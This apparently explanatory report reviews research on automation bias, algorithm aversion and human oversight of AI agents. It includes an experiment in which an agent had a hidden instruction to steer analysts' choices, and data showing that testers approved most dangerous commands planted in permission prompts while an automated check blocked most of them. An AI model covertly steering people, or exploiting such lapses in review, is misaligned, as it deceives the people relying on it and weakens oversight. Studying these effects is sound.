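A lead who has planned ten launches by hand may remember that payment tests always overrun. Someone who has only approved an agent's plans may not know this, and won't learn it by reading the proposal more slowly. Bainbridge argues from how skills develop, and doesn't predict how quickly a planner would lose them. A lead also keeps some kinds of practice, since they still negotiate with customers and hear from Ana and Ben without the agent.

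### Do low stakes exaggerate the effect?

Most experiments on AI advice recruit people who lose nothing if they get it wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They sorted studies by who took part and what they had to do:

- Five studies that found the bias used workers from Amazon's piecework site on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.
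- Two more found it among people with relevant training, but on tasks outside their normal work. In one, medical students labelled articles by topic.
- Three studies gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias.
- Four studies found little or no bias, and all four gave experts a task from their own work.

Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so skipping checks may be sensible for them. But the experts in these studies also knew more, and a simple count of studies can't separate the effects of knowledge and motivation. Ziadeh and Knoche add that in most studies that found the bias, participants had to make predictions about the future, which are harder to check.

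In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of typing mistakes but only 31% of errors in applying the rules, which suggests that knowledge matters a good deal. The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no difference, but this is weak evidence against the role of stakes because the amount was small and most people could expect to miss it.

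Professionals also follow wrong automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 7% of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up a better estimate of their own for a worse one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. An experienced project lead's rate seems likely to be closer to that 7% than to the 65% in Skitka's experiment, though neither figure comes from planning.

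Ma and colleagues found that experts working with an agent more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and steered the agent, while novices more often left important decisions to it. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task in the half hour, but they were more likely to submit an invalid solution and understood their work less well than those who stayed involved. A company that counts only finished plans could therefore reward the people who check least.

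Participants in Ma and colleagues' study who trusted the agent more felt more confident, more satisfied and less mentally burdened, but their notebooks were no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also a poor guide to how much they delegated. The study had only 20 participants, so the researchers present these patterns as hypotheses. But in a much larger sample, Beck and colleagues found that participants with a favourable view of AI and automation missed more of the AI's errors, while sceptics made more corrections, including to some figures that were right.

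### Is automation bias irrational?

The students who had the aid in the 1999 experiment could probably have watched the gauges too without much difficulty. Those without the aid watched the gauges throughout, yet they did no worse with the joystick and found the task no harder. By the checking rule, skipping a check is sometimes reasonable, but that is a weak defence of the students who had the aid.

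The strong form of the bias, in which someone sees contrary evidence and follows the system anyway, is harder to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss the objection that it may just be rational deference. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the AI is usually accurate could have good reason to switch to the AI's estimate.

They reply that doubting yourself doesn't make the system trustworthy. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows the AI's training data included too few people with such incomes, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. This is a mistake even if the officer's self-doubt is justified, because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

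The example is convincing, but it depends on that specific reason. The pathology results are less clear. The experts switched to the AI's estimate against their own judgement 67 times, which improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Chance could easily produce that split, so it doesn't show that switching was a bad policy. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches as bias, but someone who sensibly follows a good adviser will also sometimes replace a better estimate with a worse one.

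In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's past choices. Among participants who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, while 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label alone seems to have led people to trust advice that the stranger's record didn't support.

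Jovchevski and colleagues also object to strong automation bias on moral grounds. They accept that deferring to a system can be right, especially when it is far better than people at something people can't verify. But someone who acts against their own assessment may no longer be guided by their own beliefs. If they keep deferring as errors accumulate, they may also fail to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. Where organisations treat the system's output as the default that people must argue against, people may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

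Their other moral argument concerns the people a decision affects. In high-stakes work, a person stays involved so that somebody weighs the reasons for and against the particular decision. A system's good record is a reason to trust it, but not a reason for that decision. A product launch rarely has such high stakes, so the duty to examine each proposal is weaker. Ben may still ask why he has been given Ana's task, and the agent's good record doesn't explain that.

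## How often do people at work go along with AI agents?

In the coin-flip trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, 50 analysts followed their AI agent on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect was 72 points, equivalent to the coin having determined almost three of each analyst's four decisions.

The analysts spent about an hour working on invented data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise. But the board never said what it meant by productivity, and the analysts had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything:

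| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to estimate the effect | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that joined | All member farms |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

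Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, which could easily change what the board should do. The agent had a hidden instruction to take one side, but to switch if the data clearly favoured the other. None of the analysts suspected this.

The participants were qualified to disagree with the agent. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, though nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far people followed the agent. But with only 50 participants, the trial could have missed small or moderate differences.

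On 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion to give up. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. A project lead who already has a launch date in mind is in the same position, but would probably switch less often, because the lead knows the team and its customers, whereas the analysts were new to farming.

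The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce (p = 0.069). But by then, each analyst had an estimate that the agent's earlier advice had helped to produce. The coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. In the same way, a lead could ignore the agent's opinion about the launch date but still end up with the date it favoured, because they had accepted its estimates of how long each task takes.

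Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

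People who explain why they chose a statistical method usually don't say who suggested it, so the 15% doesn't prove that the other analysts were unaware of the agent's influence or were hiding it. A manager who reads the explanation will still take it for the analyst's independent judgement.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. The 72-point effect is far too large for this to matter much, but the 17-point effect is less secure. A bigger limitation is that the agent was told to argue for one side, while an ordinary agent might present both. Ordinary agents also favor some options, though. When it wasn't told which side to take, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

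Working with the agent may also have improved the analysts' work. Of the 61 people in the study, 11 chose to do the task without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, and 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in the method or the code. The 50 who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 6% of their analyses (three of 50) had such flaws. The difference in flaws is too large to be due to chance. But those who chose to work without AI may have differed in skill or in how seriously they took the task, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the agent.

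### Is it a mistake to defer when both options are defensible?

Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong advice. Neither option here was wrong, so by that definition none of these analysts over-relied on the agent. Taking a competent colleague's suggestion is a sensible way to settle a close call, and an analyst who deliberated at length over every close call would not finish the work.

The trial included one test for something closer to an error, where an analyst recommends extending the service because the agent argued for it, even though the analyst's own estimate pointed towards ending it. The agent's preference made such contradictions 23 percentage points more common, but with so few participants this could be chance (p = 0.110).

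The way the analysts reached their choices is more worrying. Whichever option the agent argued for, most analysts chose it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An analyst who had heard both arguments would have had good reason to give each less weight. The analysts had the training to work out the opposing argument themselves, and could have asked the agent for it, but often did neither.

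The options were also equally defensible only if the analyst knew nothing more about the cooperative. Yield per hectare is more useful if its farmers are short of land, and yield relative to costs is more useful if they are short of cash. In real work, an analyst could ask the board which measure it meant, and its answer would be a better reason to choose than a coin flip.

Deference also causes problems when many people follow the same agent. If ten analysts choose their methods independently and reach similar results, their agreement is some evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter much. But if all ten follow an agent that nearly always picks the same options, they may agree only because they made the same choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that widespread use of one model could create this false consensus. The German AI news site KIberblick points out in *Fachleute folgen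 dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that reviewers are unlikely to notice, because a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will find nothing wrong with any of the decisions.

Deferring to an AI agent is harmless when the choice is arbitrary, such as which of two unrelated tasks to do first. It is a mistake when the person could easily have found a reason to prefer one option and the choice matters enough to justify looking for one.

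### Permission prompts and planted commands

The analysts had only a handful of decisions to make, and each one mattered. Coding agents also ask permission for much smaller steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate could be close to ideal. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that 39% of plans were bad. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans. They already know what they want, so they can judge whether the agent has understood it. Plans also come up less often than prompts, which Anthropic estimates require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

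The launch proposal is more like a plan than a permission prompt, which is mildly encouraging. But if the agent asked separately about each reassignment and each new date, the lead would soon be answering many small requests, much as a developer does.

The 97% also excludes actions that users let the agent take without asking. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

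Approval rates can't show whether people notice the rare request that they should refuse, so Anthropic planted one. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

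| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. People are most useful as a second check when they notice what the software misses, but these testers mostly refused commands it had already blocked.

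Suppose a developer spends ten seconds on each prompt, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A developer who catches the same share of dangerous commands as the testers did would catch one about every 20 hours of answering prompts, compared with about every three hours for a developer who reads closely enough to catch 90%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it was arguing for its own product. An agent that doesn't stop to ask also gets more work done, and Anthropic advertises in the same article that business users of auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would be valuable, although small design choices are unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

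A fair comparison also needs to include how often each side refuses safe commands, since a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode. One of its customers, Gusto, found that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but this figure doesn't separate real dangers from false alarms.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, so L in the checking rule was close to zero for them, and approving prompts unread was a reasonable way to finish sooner. A developer whose command could delete a customer database has far more reason to look. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

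Anthropic also examined real sessions, where people did have something to lose. It had an AI model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given the agent riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common serious harm is overall.

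Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but this is good advice only for people who review much more carefully than the testers did.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, but sessions that reached 50 prompts may also have included more testers who were clicking quickly. Habituation during the session explains only a small part of the poor result, because testers were already missing about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

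### Reviewing code from agents

A permission prompt takes seconds to answer, but reviewing code takes longer and leaves more of a record. On GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, an agent can propose a change to a project's code by submitting a "pull request". Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025. All the projects were public and fairly popular.

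Reviewers approved agents' code more often as they gained experience with it. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approval was smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

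The 42.4% isn't comparable to the 97% for permission prompts, because a GitHub reviewer can comment without approving or rejecting anything, and the total includes those reviews.

Yu and colleagues looked for other explanations. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent mostly became more approving of each, which suggests the trend was not due to a single agent getting better.

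Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. That doesn't follow, because by the checking rule, a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer flaws should spend less time looking for them. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers often comment on things they want changed. If the code got better, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers still read every line.

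The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. They found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which is evidence against the agents simply having improved for everyone. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate. Some reviewers may also have learned with experience which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved the code they received.

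The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so the increase could reflect more careful reading or just a bigger backlog. Coding agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so today's approval rates may be quite different.

### Careful with code, casual with actions

People who review code carefully may still pay little attention to what an agent does while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

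Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the 61% includes every developer who often approved at least one of them without close review. The share was much lower for any single type, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands. This may be because a diff gives people something specific to check, or because careful people are more likely to open one.

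Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The gap does not show that warnings make people careless, because developers who approve actions unread are also more likely to have had a problem of their own.

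The developers who reported giving their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and documentation, explained only 2%. Planning was the activity where the fewest developers (34%) gave agents a high degree of autonomy.

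The survey relies on developers' own accounts of what they do. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and didn't aim for a representative sample. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The survey is better evidence that developers can take one kind of care without the other than of how common either kind is.

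It also offers a possible explanation for the gap between plans and prompts. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. They seem better at noticing when an agent isn't doing what they want than when it is doing what they want in a dangerous way. A project lead with the same habits would quickly reject an unwanted launch date but might miss that a teammate now has three tasks due on the same day.

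Some people who stop approving each action still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its tools. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and did so more often as they gained experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, particularly during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

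Watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong could be a better use of a developer's attention than answering every prompt, because the developer can skip hundreds of requests that never needed a decision. But more interruptions don't prove that people are watching closely. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. Interrupting also works only if the person notices the problem in time, which they are unlikely to do when a command deletes files in a second.

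Most of this evidence comes from software development, where agents also do much of their work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Developers can usually run the code to see whether it works, and restore an earlier version if it doesn't. A project lead can't test a launch plan before the team starts to follow it, or give a team member back a week spent on the wrong task. That should make a lead more careful than a developer, but it also means the lead will learn about mistakes later and less often.

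### Habituation or justified trust?

People who approve more and check less may have stopped paying attention, or they may have learned that the agent needs less checking, and the two can look the same in a log.

For a developer with something to lose, a drop in refusals as quick as the one among Anthropic's testers would be hard to justify. Suppose a missed dangerous command wastes ten hours, reading a prompt takes ten seconds, and a careful reader catches 90% of dangerous commands. By the checking rule, reading each prompt is worthwhile if more than about one in 3,200 is dangerous. It would take about 9,700 harmless prompts to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, but the testers' refusals had dropped sharply after 50. A developer might know from other evidence that the rate was below one in 3,200, but then the early prompts wouldn't have been worth reading either.

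This calculation doesn't make the testers irrational, because they had nothing to lose. They may have read the first few prompts out of curiosity or diligence and then stopped reading them. Repeating the experiment with developers working on their own projects could show whether people with more at stake also become less alert.

Developers who write a rule to skip prompts differ because they have made a deliberate choice. That choice may be sensible if the rule covers only commands that can't do much harm. A rule that allows almost any command is harder to defend, unless the developer has confined the agent where it can't damage anything important.

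The GitHub study could fit either explanation. To tell which is right, researchers would need to know what happened to the code after approval. If the changes that reviewers approved later caused no more bugs than their earlier ones, the lighter scrutiny was probably justified. If the later changes caused more bugs, the reviewers had relaxed too much.

Habituation can't explain much of what happened in the trial with the farming cooperative, because each analyst made only five decisions, although some may have brought habits from earlier work with agents. Justified trust explains part of it better. The agent may well have saved the analysts from serious errors, and they had good reason to rely on its code. But its skill with code didn't make it any better at judging what the board meant by productivity. Under Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, people should decide separately how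 far to trust each of these abilities, and most of the analysts seem not to have done so.

Habituation and justified trust can also affect the same person at different times. A lead may check less because the agent's proposals have been reliable, then keep approving them out of habit after an update has made them worse.

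## When do people reject AI suggestions they should accept?

A project lead who has been approving an agent's proposals out of habit can turn against it after one embarrassing mistake, then refuse proposals that would have helped. Researchers call this reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms people "algorithm aversion". *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and showed that people often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster.

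In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They had to predict how well real past students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. Participants could tie their pay to their own next ten predictions or to those of a statistical model that used the same information. Before choosing, some of them saw how 15 practice predictions had turned out. Collins, in *An example data analysis*, gives the number in each group who chose the model:

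| Results seen before choosing | Chose the model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Participants earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model was that accurate about 18% of the time and participants about 14%, so choosing the model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves.

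People who watched the model learned, correctly, that it was usually wrong. Those who had seen no results guessed that it would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was closer but still too high. They overestimated themselves even more, putting their own success rate at 33%, more than twice the real figure, so the model now looked like the worse choice.

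More than three-quarters of the group that saw both sets of results chose their own forecasts over the model's, even though they put the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%. Overconfidence doesn't explain that choice. They gave these estimates after choosing, so they may have thought differently when they chose. But across all five of the paper's experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster also chose the human.

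How much the model outperforms people may also matter. In another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, the model's errors were about half the size of participants' own. Seeing its results still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was less than half as strong.

### The opposite finding

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved their guess 45% of the way toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from people.

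The same pattern appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how much one stranger would like another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the last experiment, and on average they expected the opposite.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. By the researchers' benchmark, participants should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it. A lead could likewise take an agent's estimate more seriously than Ana's and still rely on it too little.

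### What reconciles the two findings

In both papers, most people who had not yet seen the model fail chose it over their own judgment, and aversion appeared when people saw its errors. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 66% of participants chose the model, almost the same as the 65% in the admissions experiment.

Whether people accept a model's suggestion also depends on the alternative. When participants in a study by Logg and colleagues had to choose between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own judgement.

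People are less likely to rely on a model when they are more confident in their own ability. In one of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, some participants earned money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made the task easier. They became more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was no different. Biswas and colleagues found that, among people with the same opinion of the AI's accuracy, those who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer decisions.

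Experts may be especially reluctant to accept advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they made less accurate forecasts than the online group when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy experts usually lose by ignoring algorithms, because it covers only three events and, for one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened.

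A lead's confidence causes under-reliance only when the lead overestimates their skill relative to the agent's on the question at hand. A lead who has planned ten launches may have good reason to be confident, but may well be better than the agent at judging a customer's patience and worse at spotting clashes among 40 tasks.

People resist algorithmic advice more on some tasks than on others, but it is hard to say exactly which. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Yet their own participants preferred the algorithm when predicting romantic attraction, which is also subjective. Perhaps people mind an algorithm judging their own tastes more than a stranger's. If so, Ben may object to an agent deciding which work suits him even if the lead is happy with its choice.

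### Letting people make small changes

People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test scores were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, then let them choose between its predictions and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles.

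In a later experiment with 816 people online, a much tighter limit worked about as well. When people could adjust the model's predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% chose to use it, compared with 68% when the limit was two percentiles and 47% when they could not adjust the predictions. A change of two percentiles could only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted a say in the predictions more than the power to correct mistakes. Those who could make adjustments were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

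More freedom to change the model's predictions didn't always make people more accurate. In the airline task, people who could completely overrule ten of the model's 20 predictions were no more accurate than those who could change none. They chose to use the model more often, but then changed its predictions too much.

For the launch proposal, this suggests letting the lead change the date or the reassignment before approving. But changing a plan is riskier than changing a test score, because moving one task by a day can delay everything that depends on it, and people who edit a correct AI plan can make it worse. Token control could also do harm if it persuades people to use an agent that is less accurate than they are.

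### When people override planning software

Studies of companies are closer to the lead's situation, although the software in these studies makes recommendations by formula and doesn't discuss them as an agent can. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the software's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

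Planners' large changes do more good than their small ones, probably because they make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a big customer is about to leave, and small ones when they just want to show that they contributed. Allowing only small changes makes people more willing to use the software, but it also prevents the most useful corrections.

Workers may also override software because its instructions are hard to carry out. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines Alibaba warehouses where software specifies which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which on the whole made packing slower. Sometimes workers had information the software lacked, such as that a coat would fold smaller. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too fiddly.

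The researchers then changed the software to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and to recommend a larger box for some of them from the start. In a randomised trial, this change reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut packing time by 4.5%. The old instructions used space well in theory but took too little account of the people who had to follow them. An agent that schedules Ben's week without a spare hour makes the same mistake, and a lead who rejects that schedule isn't under-relying on the agent.

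Supermarket managers overrode ordering software partly because they had a goal it didn't account for. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied five stores whose managers could change the orders that software suggested. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The software minimised stock costs but ignored the work of unloading and shelving, which the managers had to organise. A head office that counted every change as an error would have overlooked the cost of that work.

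Overrides can still be expensive. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule the company's data-driven stocking tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, but did harm with mature and declining ones. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful then. By the same reasoning, a lead should override an agent more readily on a kind of task the team has never done than on one it has done 50 times.

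These studies don't give a typical rate at which people wrongly reject good plans. Workers who change 5.8% of packing instructions may be changing too many or too few, depending on how many are bad. But the studies suggest it is useful to ask, about any refusal, whether the person can name a fact or a cost that the software left out.

### How trust moves after errors and corrections

An AI that catches other people's mistakes may get little credit for it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which 157 people planned a semester's courses with a human adviser. For some participants, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Some advisers had no AI help, some asked an AI to check the schedule, and others worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged problems on its own.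 Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

The adviser's errors reduced participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again, but seeing the AI correct those errors did not increase trust in the AI. If teams react the same way, an agent that spots a clash in the lead's plan may damage the lead's standing without improving its own. Each participant had only one short session, though, and an agent that caught errors every week might slowly earn more trust.

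People lose confidence in other people, as well as in machines, after seeing them make mistakes. When Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and another participant, confidence in that participant also fell once people had seen the participant's results. People seem most forgiving of their own errors.

A small drop in someone's estimate of an AI's accuracy can make them choose their own judgment over the AI's. A lead who thinks the agent is right 80% of the time, and would personally be right 78% of the time, needs to lower the first figure by only three percentage points to start refusing its proposals. A sudden loss of trust is therefore consistent with the findings of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy only about half as far as they should have.

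Trust also recovers slowly when people are slow to revise their view of the AI. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one after every decision, even when they had answered for themselves. A lead who keeps refusing proposals doesn't get this feedback, so their trust may not recover even if the agent has improved.

### What people want to hand over

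People may also decline an agent's help because they would rather do the work themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Participants rated how much of each of 45 tasks they would hand over to an agent, from 0 (none) to 4 ("the entire amount"). The average was 2.40 for travel, 1.96 for work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Only 11% of ratings for work tasks were 4.

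On a five-point scale, participants' average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent working alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. Participants who trusted the agent more, or who had already used AI for the task, wanted to hand over more. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to hand over less.

Logg and colleagues' participants preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, but these participants trusted a human worker more. One possible reason is that people stay in charge when they take advice but may not when they hand over a task. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Respondents explicitly asked to keep this kind of control in only 8.8% of written answers, but the question didn't mention it, so many more may have assumed they would have it. Participants were also imagining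 these agents, and may feel differently after using one for a month.

A lead may prefer to draw up the launch plan by hand because that's how they learn what everyone is working on. This preference doesn't come from misjudging the agent's accuracy, so more evidence of accuracy needn't change it. But planning by hand may take the team more time, so the decision shouldn't rest on the lead's preference alone.

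### Too much trust and too little at once

The same lead can over-rely on an agent for routine changes and under-rely on it for others. Suppose the agent once scheduled a customer demonstration on a public holiday, and the whole team noticed. The developer has since fixed the calendar, but the lead now refuses every change of date. Meanwhile, the lead approves merges and reassignments unread, because nothing has visibly gone wrong with them. Over the next 100 proposals, with ten hours lost for each flaw accepted and one for each sound proposal refused, the results are:

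| Kind of proposal | Number | Flawed | Lead's response | Hours lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merges and reassignments | 80 | 9 | Approves all | 90 |
| Changes of date | 20 | 1 | Refuses all | 19 |

The lead loses 109 hours, more than the 100 lost by approving everything, even though the lead's 80% approval rate looks like a healthy mix of trust and caution. Doing the exact reverse, refusing every merge and reassignment and approving every change of date, would lose only 81 hours.

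The lead has reacted to the error that everyone could see. People notice within a day that a demonstration is scheduled for a public holiday, but they may not notice until launch week that a merge has dropped the payment tests.

Refusing proposals after a single failure is sometimes sensible. If the agent had no access to the holiday calendar, every date it proposed was suspect until somebody gave it access. A one-off failure should change the lead's opinion much less. For example, if an agent had been right 18 times out of 20, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 86%. The lead can't tell which case applies without finding out why the agent made the mistake.

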